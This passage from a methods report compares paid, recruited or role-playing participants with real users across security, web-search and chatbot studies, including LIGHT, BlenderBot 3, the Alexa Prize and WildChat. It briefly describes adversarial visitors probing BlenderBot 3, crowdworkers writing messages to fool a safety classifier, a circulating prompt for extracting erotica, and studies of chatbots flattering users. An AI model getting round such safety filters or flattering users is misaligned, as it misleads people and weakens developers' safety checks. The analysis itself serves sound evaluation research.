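(The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose behaviour they could not confirm.)

In the two role-playing groups combined, 63 per cent of people ignored the warning page, against 36 per cent of those using their own accounts. Schechter and colleagues concluded that role-players behave less securely. Their test, which scored each person across all three logins, gave p = 0.037, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time if playing a role had no effect. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because the cleanest comparison, between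 plain role-play and own accounts, gave p = 0.18. Much of the combined gap comes from the group that was reminded about security, and the reminder did not make people more careful.

The result also depends on three people excluded from the own-account group. They said they had entered their passwords at the warning page, but the software recorded none. If they did enter them, the own-account figure rises to 11 of 25, or 44 per cent, and the gap falls to 19 points, about 1.5 standard errors. If they did not, the gap grows to 31 points. It makes sense that people would guard their own money more carefully than a fictional doctor's, but the experiment is too small to measure how much more.

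A study using only role-players would still have reached the right conclusion about the first two clues, because hardly anyone in any group heeded them. The groups differed only at the warning page, which was hard to miss. Perhaps having something to lose matters only once people have noticed that something is wrong. However, everyone saw the clues in the same order, so some of the reaction to the warning may have come from suspicion raised during the earlier logins.

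Using their own accounts did not make participants behave just as they would at home, either. In *Commentary on new usable security research*, Patrick argued that Schechter and colleagues had neglected the psychology of taking part in research, and so overestimated how often people ignore such indicators in real life. Participants had signed a consent form and were sitting in a Harvard classroom with a laptop the researchers had provided, so they had some reason to assume nobody would steal from them. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, Lee and Bauer also list the classroom as a concern, along with the reliance on students.

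Asking people to risk something of their own also affects who takes part. Three people refused to sign the consent form, citing the security of their banking data. Five others said they had forgotten their passwords or the answers to their security questions, and Schechter and colleagues could not tell whether some of them were simply reluctant. A study that uses people's own accounts therefore tends to lose the most cautious people, who might have been willing to play the role of the doctor.

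### Searches that people chose for themselves

The banking customers risked something of their own, but their tasks were still assigned to them. Russell and Grimes's *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks* compares assigned tasks with ones people choose themselves. In autumn 2005 Google, where both researchers worked, had 401 paid participants search the web from their usual computers, mostly at home. The participants resembled American internet users in age, income and education, and did not know that the study was Google's.

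In one typical assignment, participants had to imagine that they had just moved house and use a supplied postcode to find the street address of the nearest Stop N Shop grocery. For the self-chosen search, they had to think of something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about" and write down what they hoped to do with it.

| Average per task | Self-chosen | Assigned |
|---|---|---|
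| Time | 287 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Different queries | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Further queries sharing a word with the first | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Uses of the back button | 3.08 | 1.5 |

People spent almost twice as long on their own searches as on assigned ones but typed fewer queries. Dividing the averages gives about 211 seconds per query for self-chosen searches and 84 for assigned ones. Much of the extra time went on opening a result, returning to the list and trying another. So people seem to work harder on assigned tasks when effort is measured by the number of queries, but not when it is measured by time.

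Russell and Grimes think people were more engaged in their own searches, but they also point to the wording of the tasks. An assigned question gives people words to type, much as the written goals that de Vries and colleagues criticised gave participants phrases to copy. People can also use it to judge when they have finished. One participant's own goal was to "find a leather jacket", while one assigned task was to find a man's watch costing less than $200. Someone who wants a jacket may work out what would be good enough only while looking, but a participant with no interest in the watch can accept the first plausible one.

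This may explain an apparent conflict with the results from the bus service, where recruited callers stayed on the line longer than passengers. A passenger can hang up after hearing the time or seeing the bus, but a shopper browsing for a jacket has no obvious point at which to stop. An assignment replaces the point where a person would otherwise have stopped, whether that was sooner or later. If so, no single correction factor can convert the length of assigned conversations into the length of real ones.

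Part of the gap could still come from differences in what people were searching for. The assigned searches concerned local shops, products and images, while people could choose anything for their own. Russell and Grimes dropped a news task because people who switched to a dedicated news search behaved so differently. The self-chosen searches took longer than all three assigned types, which averaged between 132 and 178 seconds. But the product searches involved about as many queries as the self-chosen ones. A cleaner experiment would assign one participant's chosen search to another, so that both were looking for the same thing.

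Participants came up with even the self-chosen searches because the study asked them to, and they knew that software was recording them. Searches that people make unprompted might differ from assigned ones even more.

Russell and Grimes nevertheless recommend using both kinds of task. Assigned tasks work well for testing a particular feature, and they let the researcher know what the person is supposed to find, which records of ordinary use do not. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2009) labelled 700 web sessions by hand and then had 23 people label 252 days of their own searching. The searchers were the most accurate. It was very difficult for an outsider or a program to work out what someone had wanted, or where one task ended and the next began.

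Some researchers have since recorded people's own activities and asked them to explain what they were doing. He and Yilmaz logged participants' daily searching and browsing for five days and had them mark which task each part belonged to. *Observing Passwords in Their Natural Habitat* also uses recordings of people's own activities, taken from a project that had followed about 500 people over several years through software on their home computers. These participants still know that someone is collecting their data, but they have their own reasons for what they do.

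### Assigned tasks in chatbot studies

Chatbot researchers face the same choice, and several have said so. *ChatBench* (2025) tested how well people answer questions with an AI system's help. To compare the results with the model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in many subjects, it had to give participants the test's questions. Workers on Prolific each answered thirteen in a row. *ChatBench* acknowledges that people might behave differently if they wanted to know the answers.

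Studies of privacy and of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making a presentation, have tried to make participants care about their assigned tasks. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) put sensitive details in its task materials and subtly encouraged participants to treat them as real or as their own. The banking experiment suggests that people may guard such details less carefully than their own secrets, so the design could overstate how much people reveal. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) chose tasks with some emotional stakes, because participants who did not care about the result "could trivially declare victory".

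Asking participants whether they behaved naturally doesn't help much. In *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026), an experiment in which people discussed made-up situations with an AI, 35 of the 40 participants in one group said they would respond the same way in real life. People can be sincere about this but wrong, since few would notice typing fewer queries or stopping sooner than usual. One participant who disagreed said that in real life "I would actually have a history with the person".

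Without that history, a participant has no past incidents to bring up when the chatbot disagrees. This is one way a test could understate how often a chatbot flatters people with personal troubles, as in the first section's worked example.

Researchers can recruit people without giving them tasks. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, participants spent about two weeks asking the researchers' chatbot whatever they would normally ask one. They made 90 queries each on average, which together covered every category of text-based task in a classification of ordinary ChatGPT use. Researchers can also compare assigned and free conversations directly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) gave some participants daily conversation prompts and let others choose their own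 topics.

Success is harder to judge when people pursue their own purposes, just as it was with web searches. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used a language model to label whether users in real chat records had completed their tasks. Two human annotators agreed with only 52 and 39 per cent of its labels in a sample that deliberately over-represented the rarer labels. Across all conversations, their estimated agreement was 72 and 81 per cent. Many of the conversations the model marked as incomplete contained no definite task, including some in which the user had typed only "Hi".

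## Social chatbots built with paid workers and then opened to the public

People talk to social chatbots for company or amusement, so developers have to judge the chatbots by what users say, how long they stay and how they rate the conversation, rather than by counting completed tasks. Developers have often paid crowdworkers to write the conversations used to train these chatbots.

Three projects tried their chatbots on recruited people and also opened them to the public. LIGHT (2020) was a fantasy game from Facebook. BlenderBot 3 (2022–23) was a general chatbot from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Alexa Prize, launched in 2016, was a contest in which universities built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. All three projects have ended, and their chatbots were far weaker than the assistants of 2026, so their error rates don't apply to current systems. The differences between paid and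 unpaid people probably apply better, although people now expect more of a chatbot.

### Crowdworkers and players in a fantasy game

In LIGHT, each person talks in character as someone in a medieval world, such as a thief. Facebook's researchers first paid 1,052 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk to act out conversations in pairs, which gave them about 111,000 messages for training a model. They then turned this into a free online game, described in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020). In each round, a player and a model exchanged six messages each, and then the player chose whether to start another round or leave. Players earned stars for staying in character and competed on a leaderboard. The researchers advertised the game but did not pay anyone to play it.

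| | Crowdworkers | Players |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,052 | 13,188 |
| Messages they wrote | 110,877 | 230,992 |
| Conversation partner | Another crowdworker | A model |
| Average words per message | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| Accuracy of a model trained on equal numbers of their messages | 80.63% | 83.59% |

The players wrote more casually than the crowdworkers and wanted more action. They used "ur" 93 times as often, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "stab" 8.5 times as often. The crowdworkers mentioned peasants and fields about twice as often as the players. Shuster and colleagues say the crowdworkers were more willing to discuss dry topics such as taxes or last year's harvest.

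Payment can't explain all of these differences, because the crowdworkers were talking to each other and the players to a model. People may write less to a machine, or copy its style. Crowdworkers also don't always write long messages. In PersonaChat, another dataset that Shuster and colleagues list, messages averaged 11.9 words, the same as the LIGHT players', while in Wizard of Wikipedia they averaged 19.7. The instructions people get may therefore affect length as much as payment does. To isolate the effect of payment, the researchers would have needed to compare crowdworkers' and players' messages to the same model.

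The accuracy figures come from a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick the real next message out of twenty. Training on players' messages gave the better score, but the test conversations also came from players. On crowdworkers' conversations the advantage seems to reverse. A model trained only on crowdworkers' messages scored 87.12 per cent there, while one apparently trained only on players' messages scored 82.32 per cent on a similar set. So models did best on conversations from the group whose messages they were trained on, and a game developer still has good reason to prefer players' messages. Training on all the messages from both groups gave the best score on players' conversations, 87.2 per cent.

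Players' messages also cost about a fifth as much as crowdworkers'. To reach 80.63 per cent accuracy, the researchers would have had to spend more than eight times as much on crowdworkers as on attracting players. This includes the cost of the adverts but not the work of designing a game that people want to play.

### The larger model that players left

The game randomly assigned players to different models and recorded how often they went on to another round. Players were 3.2 percentage points (±0.7) less likely to continue after talking to a model with 622 million parameters than after talking to one with 90 million. Shuster and colleagues had expected the larger model to do better. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) To find out why it did worse, the researchers paid crowdworkers to talk to one version of each model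 and mark any faults in each reply.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Players who went on to another round | 73.6% | 70.6% |
| Crowdworkers' overall rating | 3.67 | 3.69 |
| Replies that contradicted something earlier | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Replies with the wrong character or place | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Replies off the topic | 8.4% | 6.0% |
| Repetitive or boring replies | 2.1% | 5.3% |

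The crowdworkers did notice the problem, marking the larger model's replies as repetitive or boring two and a half times as often as the smaller model's. Yet they rated the two models almost identically overall, even though the question asked how much fun they had and whether they would have a similar conversation again. A likely reason is that only the players could leave freely, and they may tolerate a mistake in an entertaining conversation but not boredom.

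The rating test was also small, with about 90 conversations per model. If individual ratings typically varied by about one point, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, and the test could easily have missed a modest preference. The 3-point gap between these two versions isn't convincing by itself either, since each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. The 3.2-point average across several versions is stronger evidence.

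A developer who looked only at the total number of errors would have chosen the larger model. The figures for boring replies were a warning, but the crowdworkers' results did not show how much weight to give it.

### Hostile visitors

Meta built BlenderBot 3 largely on crowdworkers' conversations (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022) and opened it to adults in the United States in August 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analyses 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months of public use and reports that around 30 per cent of participants were adversarial or toxic. Some were testing the chatbot's limits, while others repeatedly sent offensive messages.

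The 30 per cent is a share of conversations, not of people, and it depends on the threshold the researchers chose. They counted a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. These conversations were 26 per cent of the total and contained 29 per cent of the messages that visitors sent. The share of conversations rises to 42 per cent with a threshold of 2 per cent, and to 47 per cent with a threshold of 1 per cent. At the 5 per cent threshold, one flagged message is enough in any conversation of fewer than 20 messages. Xu and colleagues call the split "relatively arbitrary", but it does reflect a real difference. Crowdworkers who read samples of the visitors' messages judged 23 per cent inappropriate in the adversarial conversations and 4.8 per cent in the others.

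These visitors had a large effect on the chatbot's misbehaviour rate. Crowdworkers judged 0.59 per cent of its replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4 per cent in adversarial ones. Since 29 per cent of its replies were in adversarial conversations, the overall rate works out as

0.71 × 0.59 + 0.29 × 2.4 ≈ 1.1 per cent

and more than three-fifths of that comes from the second term. A test in which everyone was polite would have found only about half the true rate. Asking every participant to be hostile would have more than doubled it. This is a mix difference, as in the first section, but with kinds of user in place of topics.

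Hostility is hard to predict before a release because it partly depends on how people hear about the chatbot. Xu and colleagues had run a small trial with visitors who came through adverts, and saw far fewer adversarial conversations and much less talk of divisive politics than after the launch. Once the press had covered the launch, many visitors wanted to discuss politics, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. The researchers give no figures for this contrast, and the earlier report by Shuster and colleagues raises some doubt about it. Crowdworkers in that study judged messages from early visitors, also attracted by adverts, and found 31 per cent of the messages bad. They judged 42 per cent of the bad messages rude or inappropriate, which is about 13 per cent of all messages, compared with 10.3 per cent after the launch. The two reports may describe different groups of early visitors,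 but publicity may have changed what people talked about more than how rude they were.

Other chatbots have attracted abuse too, as have the assistants in public collections of chatbot conversations. *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019) used keywords to search 600,000 conversations with American customers and found abuse, mostly sexual, in about 5 per cent of the corpus. It cites earlier reports of 11 and 30 per cent. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), annotators read 6,837 examples from conversations with three chatbots, and 27 per cent of the examples were labelled abusive by at least one annotator. These figures can't be compared directly, because a keyword search misses abuse that uses ordinary words, and requiring only one annotator to label an example abusive is a low threshold.

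A chatbot's design also affects how people behave. In *ConvAbuse*, an Alexa Prize chatbot with a female name and voice received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than a chatbot with no gender, though the two may also have had different users. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a report on another Alexa Prize chatbot, compares ways of answering an offensive remark. People were less likely to make another one when the chatbot used their name and politely changed the subject, and more likely to when it used their name and asked why they had said it. In LIGHT, most players behaved well, and Xu and colleagues think having a character to play and a score to earn helped.

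This would also help explain why people's messages were good training material in LIGHT but not for BlenderBot 3. Adding all the visitors' messages to the training data for a small version of BlenderBot lowered the share of replies that an automatic judge rated good from 82.9 to 79.0 per cent. Hostility may not be the only reason, because a visitor's questions are not always a suitable model for a chatbot's answers. In LIGHT both sides were playing characters, so the model could learn directly from the player.

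### A safety classifier tested on its own misses

The same safety classifier also checked each reply that BlenderBot 3 drafted on the website. If it classified a draft as unsafe, the visitor saw a change of subject instead. Meta had trained the classifier on four existing datasets. Crowdworkers had produced three of them, in some cases by trying to get past a classifier or provoke a chatbot, and the fourth consisted of comments from Wikipedia. After the launch, Xu and colleagues tested the classifier on conversations from the website, then trained a new version with some of those conversations added to the training data.

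| Test messages | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 website | 51.4 | 98.4 |
| Crowdworkers provoking chatbots (BAD) | 80.5 | 80.5 |
| Wikipedia comments (WikiToxic) | 84.0 | 84.4 |
| Crowdworkers trying to fool a classifier (BBFI Adversarial) | 86.2 | 78.7 |
| Crowdworkers writing ordinary offensive messages (BBFI Standard) | 93.6 | 93.8 |

The scores combine the share of unsafe messages the classifier catches with the share of flagged messages that are unsafe. A perfect score is 100.

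The drop to 51 is weaker evidence than it seems that tests with crowdworkers overstate safety in real use, because the comparison is partly unfair. Suppose the chatbot drafts 100 unsafe replies and the filter stops 80 of them. Visitors see only the other 20, so the conversations that the researchers later collect contain only those 20. The same filter would catch none of them in a test, even though it stopped 80 per cent of the unsafe drafts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a note to their results. The actual score was well above zero, presumably because the test also included visitors' own messages, which stayed in the conversation even when the filter flagged them.

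The classifier had another advantage on the older tests, because it had trained on messages from the same four sources. It seems fairer to count this against the classifier, since a developer who has only crowdworkers' data before a release is in the same position. The retrained version had the same advantage on the website's messages. Its score of 98 suggests that a classifier could learn patterns in the missed messages, but not that it would do as well with a different group of visitors. Retraining may also have hurt performance on one of the public datasets, where the score fell by 7.5 points, although Xu and colleagues describe performance on those datasets as unaffected.

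A fairer test would be to save a random sample of the chatbot's drafts before filtering, including the blocked ones, and have people label them all. Without those labels, nobody can tell how much of the fall from the 80s and 90s to 51 came from real users being different and how much came from testing the filter on its own mistakes.

### Visitors' thumbs and crowdworkers' labels

Visitors to the BlenderBot website could mark any reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Xu and colleagues used these votes to train a reward model, which predicts whether people will think a reply is good and can guide the chatbot's training. They trained another reward model on labels from crowdworkers who had read the same kind of conversation.

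The crowdworkers' labels gave 88.8 per cent accuracy, against 80.7 per cent for the visitors' votes, even though there were only 22,928 labels and 94,428 votes. In a separate check, fewer than 2,000 labels gave a better result than all the votes.

However, the labels in the accuracy test also came from annotators, and the researchers kept only examples on which all three annotators agreed. The test therefore measured how well each model predicted annotators' opinions. A test of which replies visitors would like might have favoured the model trained on visitors' votes. One comparison avoids this problem by measuring how closely a chatbot's replies match answers that members of the research lab wrote. The chatbot trained with a reward model based on votes scored 16.8, and the one whose reward model also used crowdworkers' labels and safety data scored 17.5. So the labels probably did help,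 but by less than the 8-point gap in accuracy suggests.

Malicious votes could explain the visitors' poorer result. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tested this danger with a benchmark in which some contributors deliberately gave wrong labels. When half of the contributors were "trolls", a classifier's error rate rose from 4 to 31 per cent. The best filter reduced it to 12 per cent by looking at each contributor's whole record, since someone who gives one false label is likely to give more. In the real votes, though, removing users who looked unreliable raised accuracy only from 80.7 to 82.0 per cent. Either the filter missed most of the trolls or malice was a small part of the problem. Xu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because much of the feedback seemed genuine even in adversarial conversations.

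More of the gap may come from honest disagreement. Crowdworkers approved of 90 per cent of the replies that visitors had liked, but also of about half of those that visitors had disliked. As with web searches, an outsider can't always tell what the person wanted. The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is counted. In the earlier report, Shuster and colleagues treated a reply as disliked if any of three crowdworkers disliked it, and by that rule crowdworkers agreed with 79 per cent of the visitors' dislikes but only 70 per cent of their likes.

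Votes by visitors were a particularly poor measure of safety. They marked about 0.1 per cent of replies as inappropriate, whereas crowdworkers reading a sample judged 1.1 per cent inappropriate. A company that relied on votes would have put the rate at about a tenth of the crowdworkers' figure. Most visitors never voted, and someone who provokes a chatbot into saying something rude has little reason to report it.

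Crowdworkers and website visitors did agree that the final chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, was better than the original. Xu and colleagues had used the website's conversations to train it. Crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for the original. On the website, likes rose from 2.12 to 3.47 per cent of replies and dislikes fell from 1.63 to 1.40 per cent. The website trial covered 957 conversations, or roughly 11,000 replies, so the rise in likes is probably real, but the fall in dislikes could be due to chance. The visitors' votes are the more independent check, because crowdworkers' labels had helped to train the new chatbot.

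### Paid testers and real users on Alexa

Anyone in the United States with an Alexa device could say "Alexa, let's chat" to reach one of the Alexa Prize chatbots, and Alexa asked for a rating from 1 to 5 at the end. *What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) covers one of these chatbots and also includes its conversations with paid testers at the company, whose main job was to help collect data. The paper describes the testers as "much more proactive" than real users but doesn't measure the difference.

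Conversations with paid testers averaged 14.5 turns, where a turn is one remark from the person and one reply. The main set of 6,215 rated conversations with real users averaged 10.3 turns, while the 132 real conversations that the researchers set aside for testing averaged 14.3. The gap between the testers and the main set resembles the pattern in the bus studies, where recruited callers stayed longer. However, there were only 87 conversations with testers, and the difference may depend more on which real conversations are used for comparison than on who was paid.

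The choice of people mattered more when Ghazarian and colleagues compared two automatic scorers of the chatbot's replies. One was trained on annotators' labels, and the other was trained to predict how positive the person's next remark would sound and whether they would end the conversation. The table shows the correlation between each scorer's results and annotators' judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

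| | Real users' conversations | Paid testers' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on annotators' labels | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Scorer trained on people's reactions | 0.22 | 0.35 |

Which scorer did better depended on whether the conversations came from testers or real users, though both scorers were weak. The first had an advantage with real users because it had been trained on labelled conversations from the same source. Testers may also talk in a way that suits the second, but the researchers didn't investigate this.

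The annotators were not much better at predicting what real users thought. Their average judgement of the replies in a conversation had a correlation of 0.50 with their own overall ratings but only 0.16 with users' ratings. The tone of the users' remarks had a higher correlation with users' ratings, at 0.38. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that annotators read a transcript and can look back at it, while users heard the conversation once and may have forgotten the beginning. The transcript also leaves out the tone of voice.

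Judges and the public agreed more closely when ranking whole chatbots. In the 2017 contest, more than a thousand Amazon employees volunteered as judges. Like the public, they talked to chatbots assigned at random from the same 15. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the judges' ranking and the public's, whereas the ranking of the bus systems reversed. One reason may be that the 15 chatbots varied a great deal in quality, which makes them easier to rank. Even so, if this is the usual rank correlation, a typical chatbot's position differed by about one and a half places between the two rankings. Three chatbots went to the final, so a difference of that size could change which ones got in.

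The judges' ratings were also 20 per cent lower than the public's, but the two groups answered different questions. Judges rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was, while the public said how they felt about talking to the chatbot again. Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, found a gap of the same size when they recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate how engaging the chatbots were. The recruits gave an average of 2.4, against 3 from all users, and the researchers suspect that people give lower ratings when they are looking for a particular quality. Familiarity may explain part of the gap, because users who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice gave 2.8.

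Conversations in the contest's closed final were much longer than the public's. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Khatri, Pan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the 2017 winner averaged 10 minutes 22 seconds in the final. Half of the public's conversations with the three finalists ended within 1 minute 53 seconds, and nine in ten within 8 minutes 8 seconds. A few long conversations can raise an average, so it is not directly comparable with the public figures, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The final's rules probably explain most of the gap. In the following year's final, at least, one person talked to the chatbot and the conversation ended only when most of the three judges wanted it to. Despite the longer conversations, the winner's rating in the final was 3.17, below the 3.45 that the public's average for the finalists had reached.

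The public's behaviour could mislead the organisers too. Khatri and colleagues describe two sudden jumps in conversation length in 2017, both when teams added games and quizzes to get higher ratings and keep people talking. Amazon told the teams to remove the games and quizzes, which it banned the next year. Users may well have enjoyed the quizzes, but Amazon had set up the contest to improve conversation.

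## Public collections of chatbot conversations compared

Outside researchers study AI assistants mostly through a handful of public collections of conversations. Some contain conversations that people wrote on request. Others record people using a chatbot for their own reasons, and researchers often call those conversations "in the wild". Nobody assigned the tasks in them, but the people and their requests may still not be typical of ChatGPT's users, as is the case in the best-known collection.

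### Who wrote the prompts

Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,011 prompts in Dolly, a collection meant for training assistants. Volunteers wrote the conversations in Open Assistant, some as the user and others as the assistant. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, recorded on a website that included Chatbot Arena, so the user messages came mostly from visitors trying out models.

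Two collections consist of conversations that people chose to make public. ShareGPT was a website where ChatGPT users could post their conversations. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Internet Archive for public share links from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and gathered 142,808 conversations from them.

WildChat users got free access to a chatbot in return for consent to publish their conversations. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that the team put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then click OK on a second message warning that their data might be published. The first release covers April 2023 to May 2024.

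Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with the earlier collections. The ShareChat row below comes from Yan and colleagues, who used the same tools to count tokens (words or pieces of words) and flag messages.

| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Conversations | User tokens per turn | Turns per conversation | Languages | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Company employees | 15,011 | 110 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00% |
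| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 46,283 | 33 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.53% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors trying models | 1,000,000 | 70 | 2.0 | 65 | 3.08% |
| ShareGPT | Users who shared | 94,145 | 94 | 3.5 | 41 | 0.16% |
| WildChat | Users given free access | 1,039,785 | 296 | 2.5 | 68 | 6.05% |
| ShareChat | Users who shared | 142,808 | 135 | 4.6 | 95 | 2.9% |

Medians would be a better guide than averages to the length of a typical message in these collections, because a few very long messages can raise an average. WildChat's user messages average 296 tokens, more than four times the average in LMSYS-Chat-1M. But their standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, over five times the mean, which can only happen if a small number of messages are enormous. For example, 97 messages of 50 tokens and three of 8,250 also average 296. A typical WildChat message could easily be shorter than a typical Dolly prompt.

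The last column shows how often OpenAI's moderation tool, an automatic classifier, marked a user's message as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise unsafe. The tool flagged almost nothing that Databricks' employees wrote, as one would expect from people writing for their employer. In WildChat, 89 per cent of the flagged messages were sexual.

These rates are less exact than they look, because Zhao and colleagues checked only 1,000 examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M. If the examples were whole conversations, they contained about 2,000 user turns, and the rate of 3.08 per cent represents about 62 flagged messages. The margin of error is then at least 0.75 percentage points either way, and probably more, because someone who sends one such message often sends several. WildChat's rate is still clearly higher than LMSYS-Chat-1M's. Yan and colleagues describe ShareChat's 2.9 per cent as considerably lower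 than both, but the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample is far too small to support the comparison with that dataset.

The share of messages flagged also depends on the classifier. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.1 per cent of WildChat's user messages. Only 3.7 per cent were flagged by both tools, and 10.5 per cent by at least one. When Zhao and colleagues read messages that only one tool had flagged, they judged most of them unsafe, so the 6.05 per cent in the table is probably too low.

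The percentage of messages on a topic also doesn't measure how many people wrote about it. One well-known prompt for getting erotica out of ChatGPT appears 3,903 times in WildChat, but only 211 users sent it.

### How researchers compare two collections

Zhao and colleagues also compared the collections' opening messages in two ways that don't require any categories. In the first, they trained a copy of a small language model, Llama-2 7B, on 70 per cent of one collection and measured how well it predicted messages from the others. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its average surprise at a text of N tokens is

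L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a model trained on collection A has a low L on collection B, then A probably contains the kinds of message found in B. The model trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any model except the ones trained on those collections, and it came close to the best score on Dolly.

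This suggests that WildChat is broad, but a broad collection can still have the wrong proportions. For example, a million conversations that were mostly erotica could include plenty of everything else. The comparison also favours large collections. Seventy per cent of WildChat is far more text than 70 per cent of Dolly, and a model may predict better just because it was trained on more text. The LIGHT researchers avoided this problem by training on equal numbers of messages from crowdworkers and players. A few very long messages can also dominate the average if every token counts equally.

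The second method maps messages by meaning. An embedding model turns each message into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for messages that have similar meanings. Zhao and colleagues took 10,000 opening messages from each collection and used an algorithm called t-SNE to arrange them in two dimensions, with similar messages close together. WildChat's points overlapped almost completely with those of every other collection and also covered areas where that collection had none. Using equal samples prevents a collection from covering more of the map just because it is larger. But t-SNE mainly preserves which messages are neighbours, so a large area on the map doesn't necessarily represent a common kind of message.

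Neither method can show what happens after the first message. Recruited callers and passengers using the Pittsburgh bus information phone line differed in how long they stayed on the call and how often they interrupted, which a comparison of opening requests would not have shown.

To compare proportions, researchers sort conversations into categories with a classifier, usually another language model, and measure how far apart the shares are. One common measure is the total variation distance,

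D = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

where p(k) and q(k) are the shares of category k in the two collections. D is the smallest share of conversations that would have to change category for the two collections to match.

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, use this distance to compare real conversations with simulated ones on features such as the user's aims, emotions and feedback. For message length and errors they use the Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the values are, so a difference between 10 and 1,000 words counts for more than one between 10 and 20. The real conversations are 1,000 from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task. This sample leaves out much ordinary use, since about 59 per cent of WildChat's conversations end after one turn.

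Categories chosen in advance can miss differences nobody thought of. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, had a language model read two sets of prompts and propose properties that distinguish them, then had a second model rank the proposals. They compared two tabs of the Chatbot Arena website, one for ordinary models and one for models that can search the web. In the search tab people mostly wanted facts and help with decisions, often involving recent information, while in the ordinary tab they wanted problem-solving, programming help and creative writing. The comparison shows that people on the same website ask for different things depending on what the page offers, although different visitors may also have chosen different tabs. The method doesn't measure the size of the differences.

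### Heavy users and automated traffic

Researchers have trained models on WildChat, built benchmarks from it and used it as a stand-in for production traffic. All three work better if WildChat's users resemble other chatbot users.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from April to September 2024. Their paper, *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, also produced the task-completion labels described earlier. They sampled users at random from groups that had been active on different numbers of days. The table shows some of the topics on which the groups differed.

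| Share of conversations | Copilot, active 1–10 days | Copilot, active 26 days or more | WildChat, active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat's users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users. They measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical. For topics, the divergence from WildChat was 0.28 for Copilot's occasional users and 0.19 for its frequent ones. But even occasional WildChat users had more than three times the share of creative writing of frequent Copilot users.

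Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because Microsoft attached it to a search engine. Simple factual lookups made up 62 per cent of Copilot conversations at the start of the study and 49 per cent by the end. People's expectations of Bing probably explain part of the gap, as the two tabs of Chatbot Arena would suggest.

Keeping only heavy users' first few conversations probably wouldn't correct for their effect on a collection. People who became frequent Copilot users already differed from occasional users at the start, and their habits changed little afterwards.

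Fiction shows how much a few people can affect the totals. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34 per cent of the English conversations in WildChat's first release asked for fiction, including role play and erotica. They estimated that about 10,000 users made these requests. Two per cent of those users, or roughly 200 people, produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations (over 150,000). Some users requested variations on the same story for months. When the researchers counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell to 7.1 per cent.

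A company can count conversations to learn how often its model will face a request for fiction, or count people to learn how many of its customers write fiction. Applying the conversation figure to another service is risky, however, because a different group of 200 enthusiasts could have changed it a great deal. Researchers can't count people in LMSYS-Chat-1M because its public release has no user identifiers (Kireyev 2026, *RAW*).

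WildChat identifies people only by their internet address. Someone who moves from home to a café therefore appears as two people, and a whole office may appear as one.

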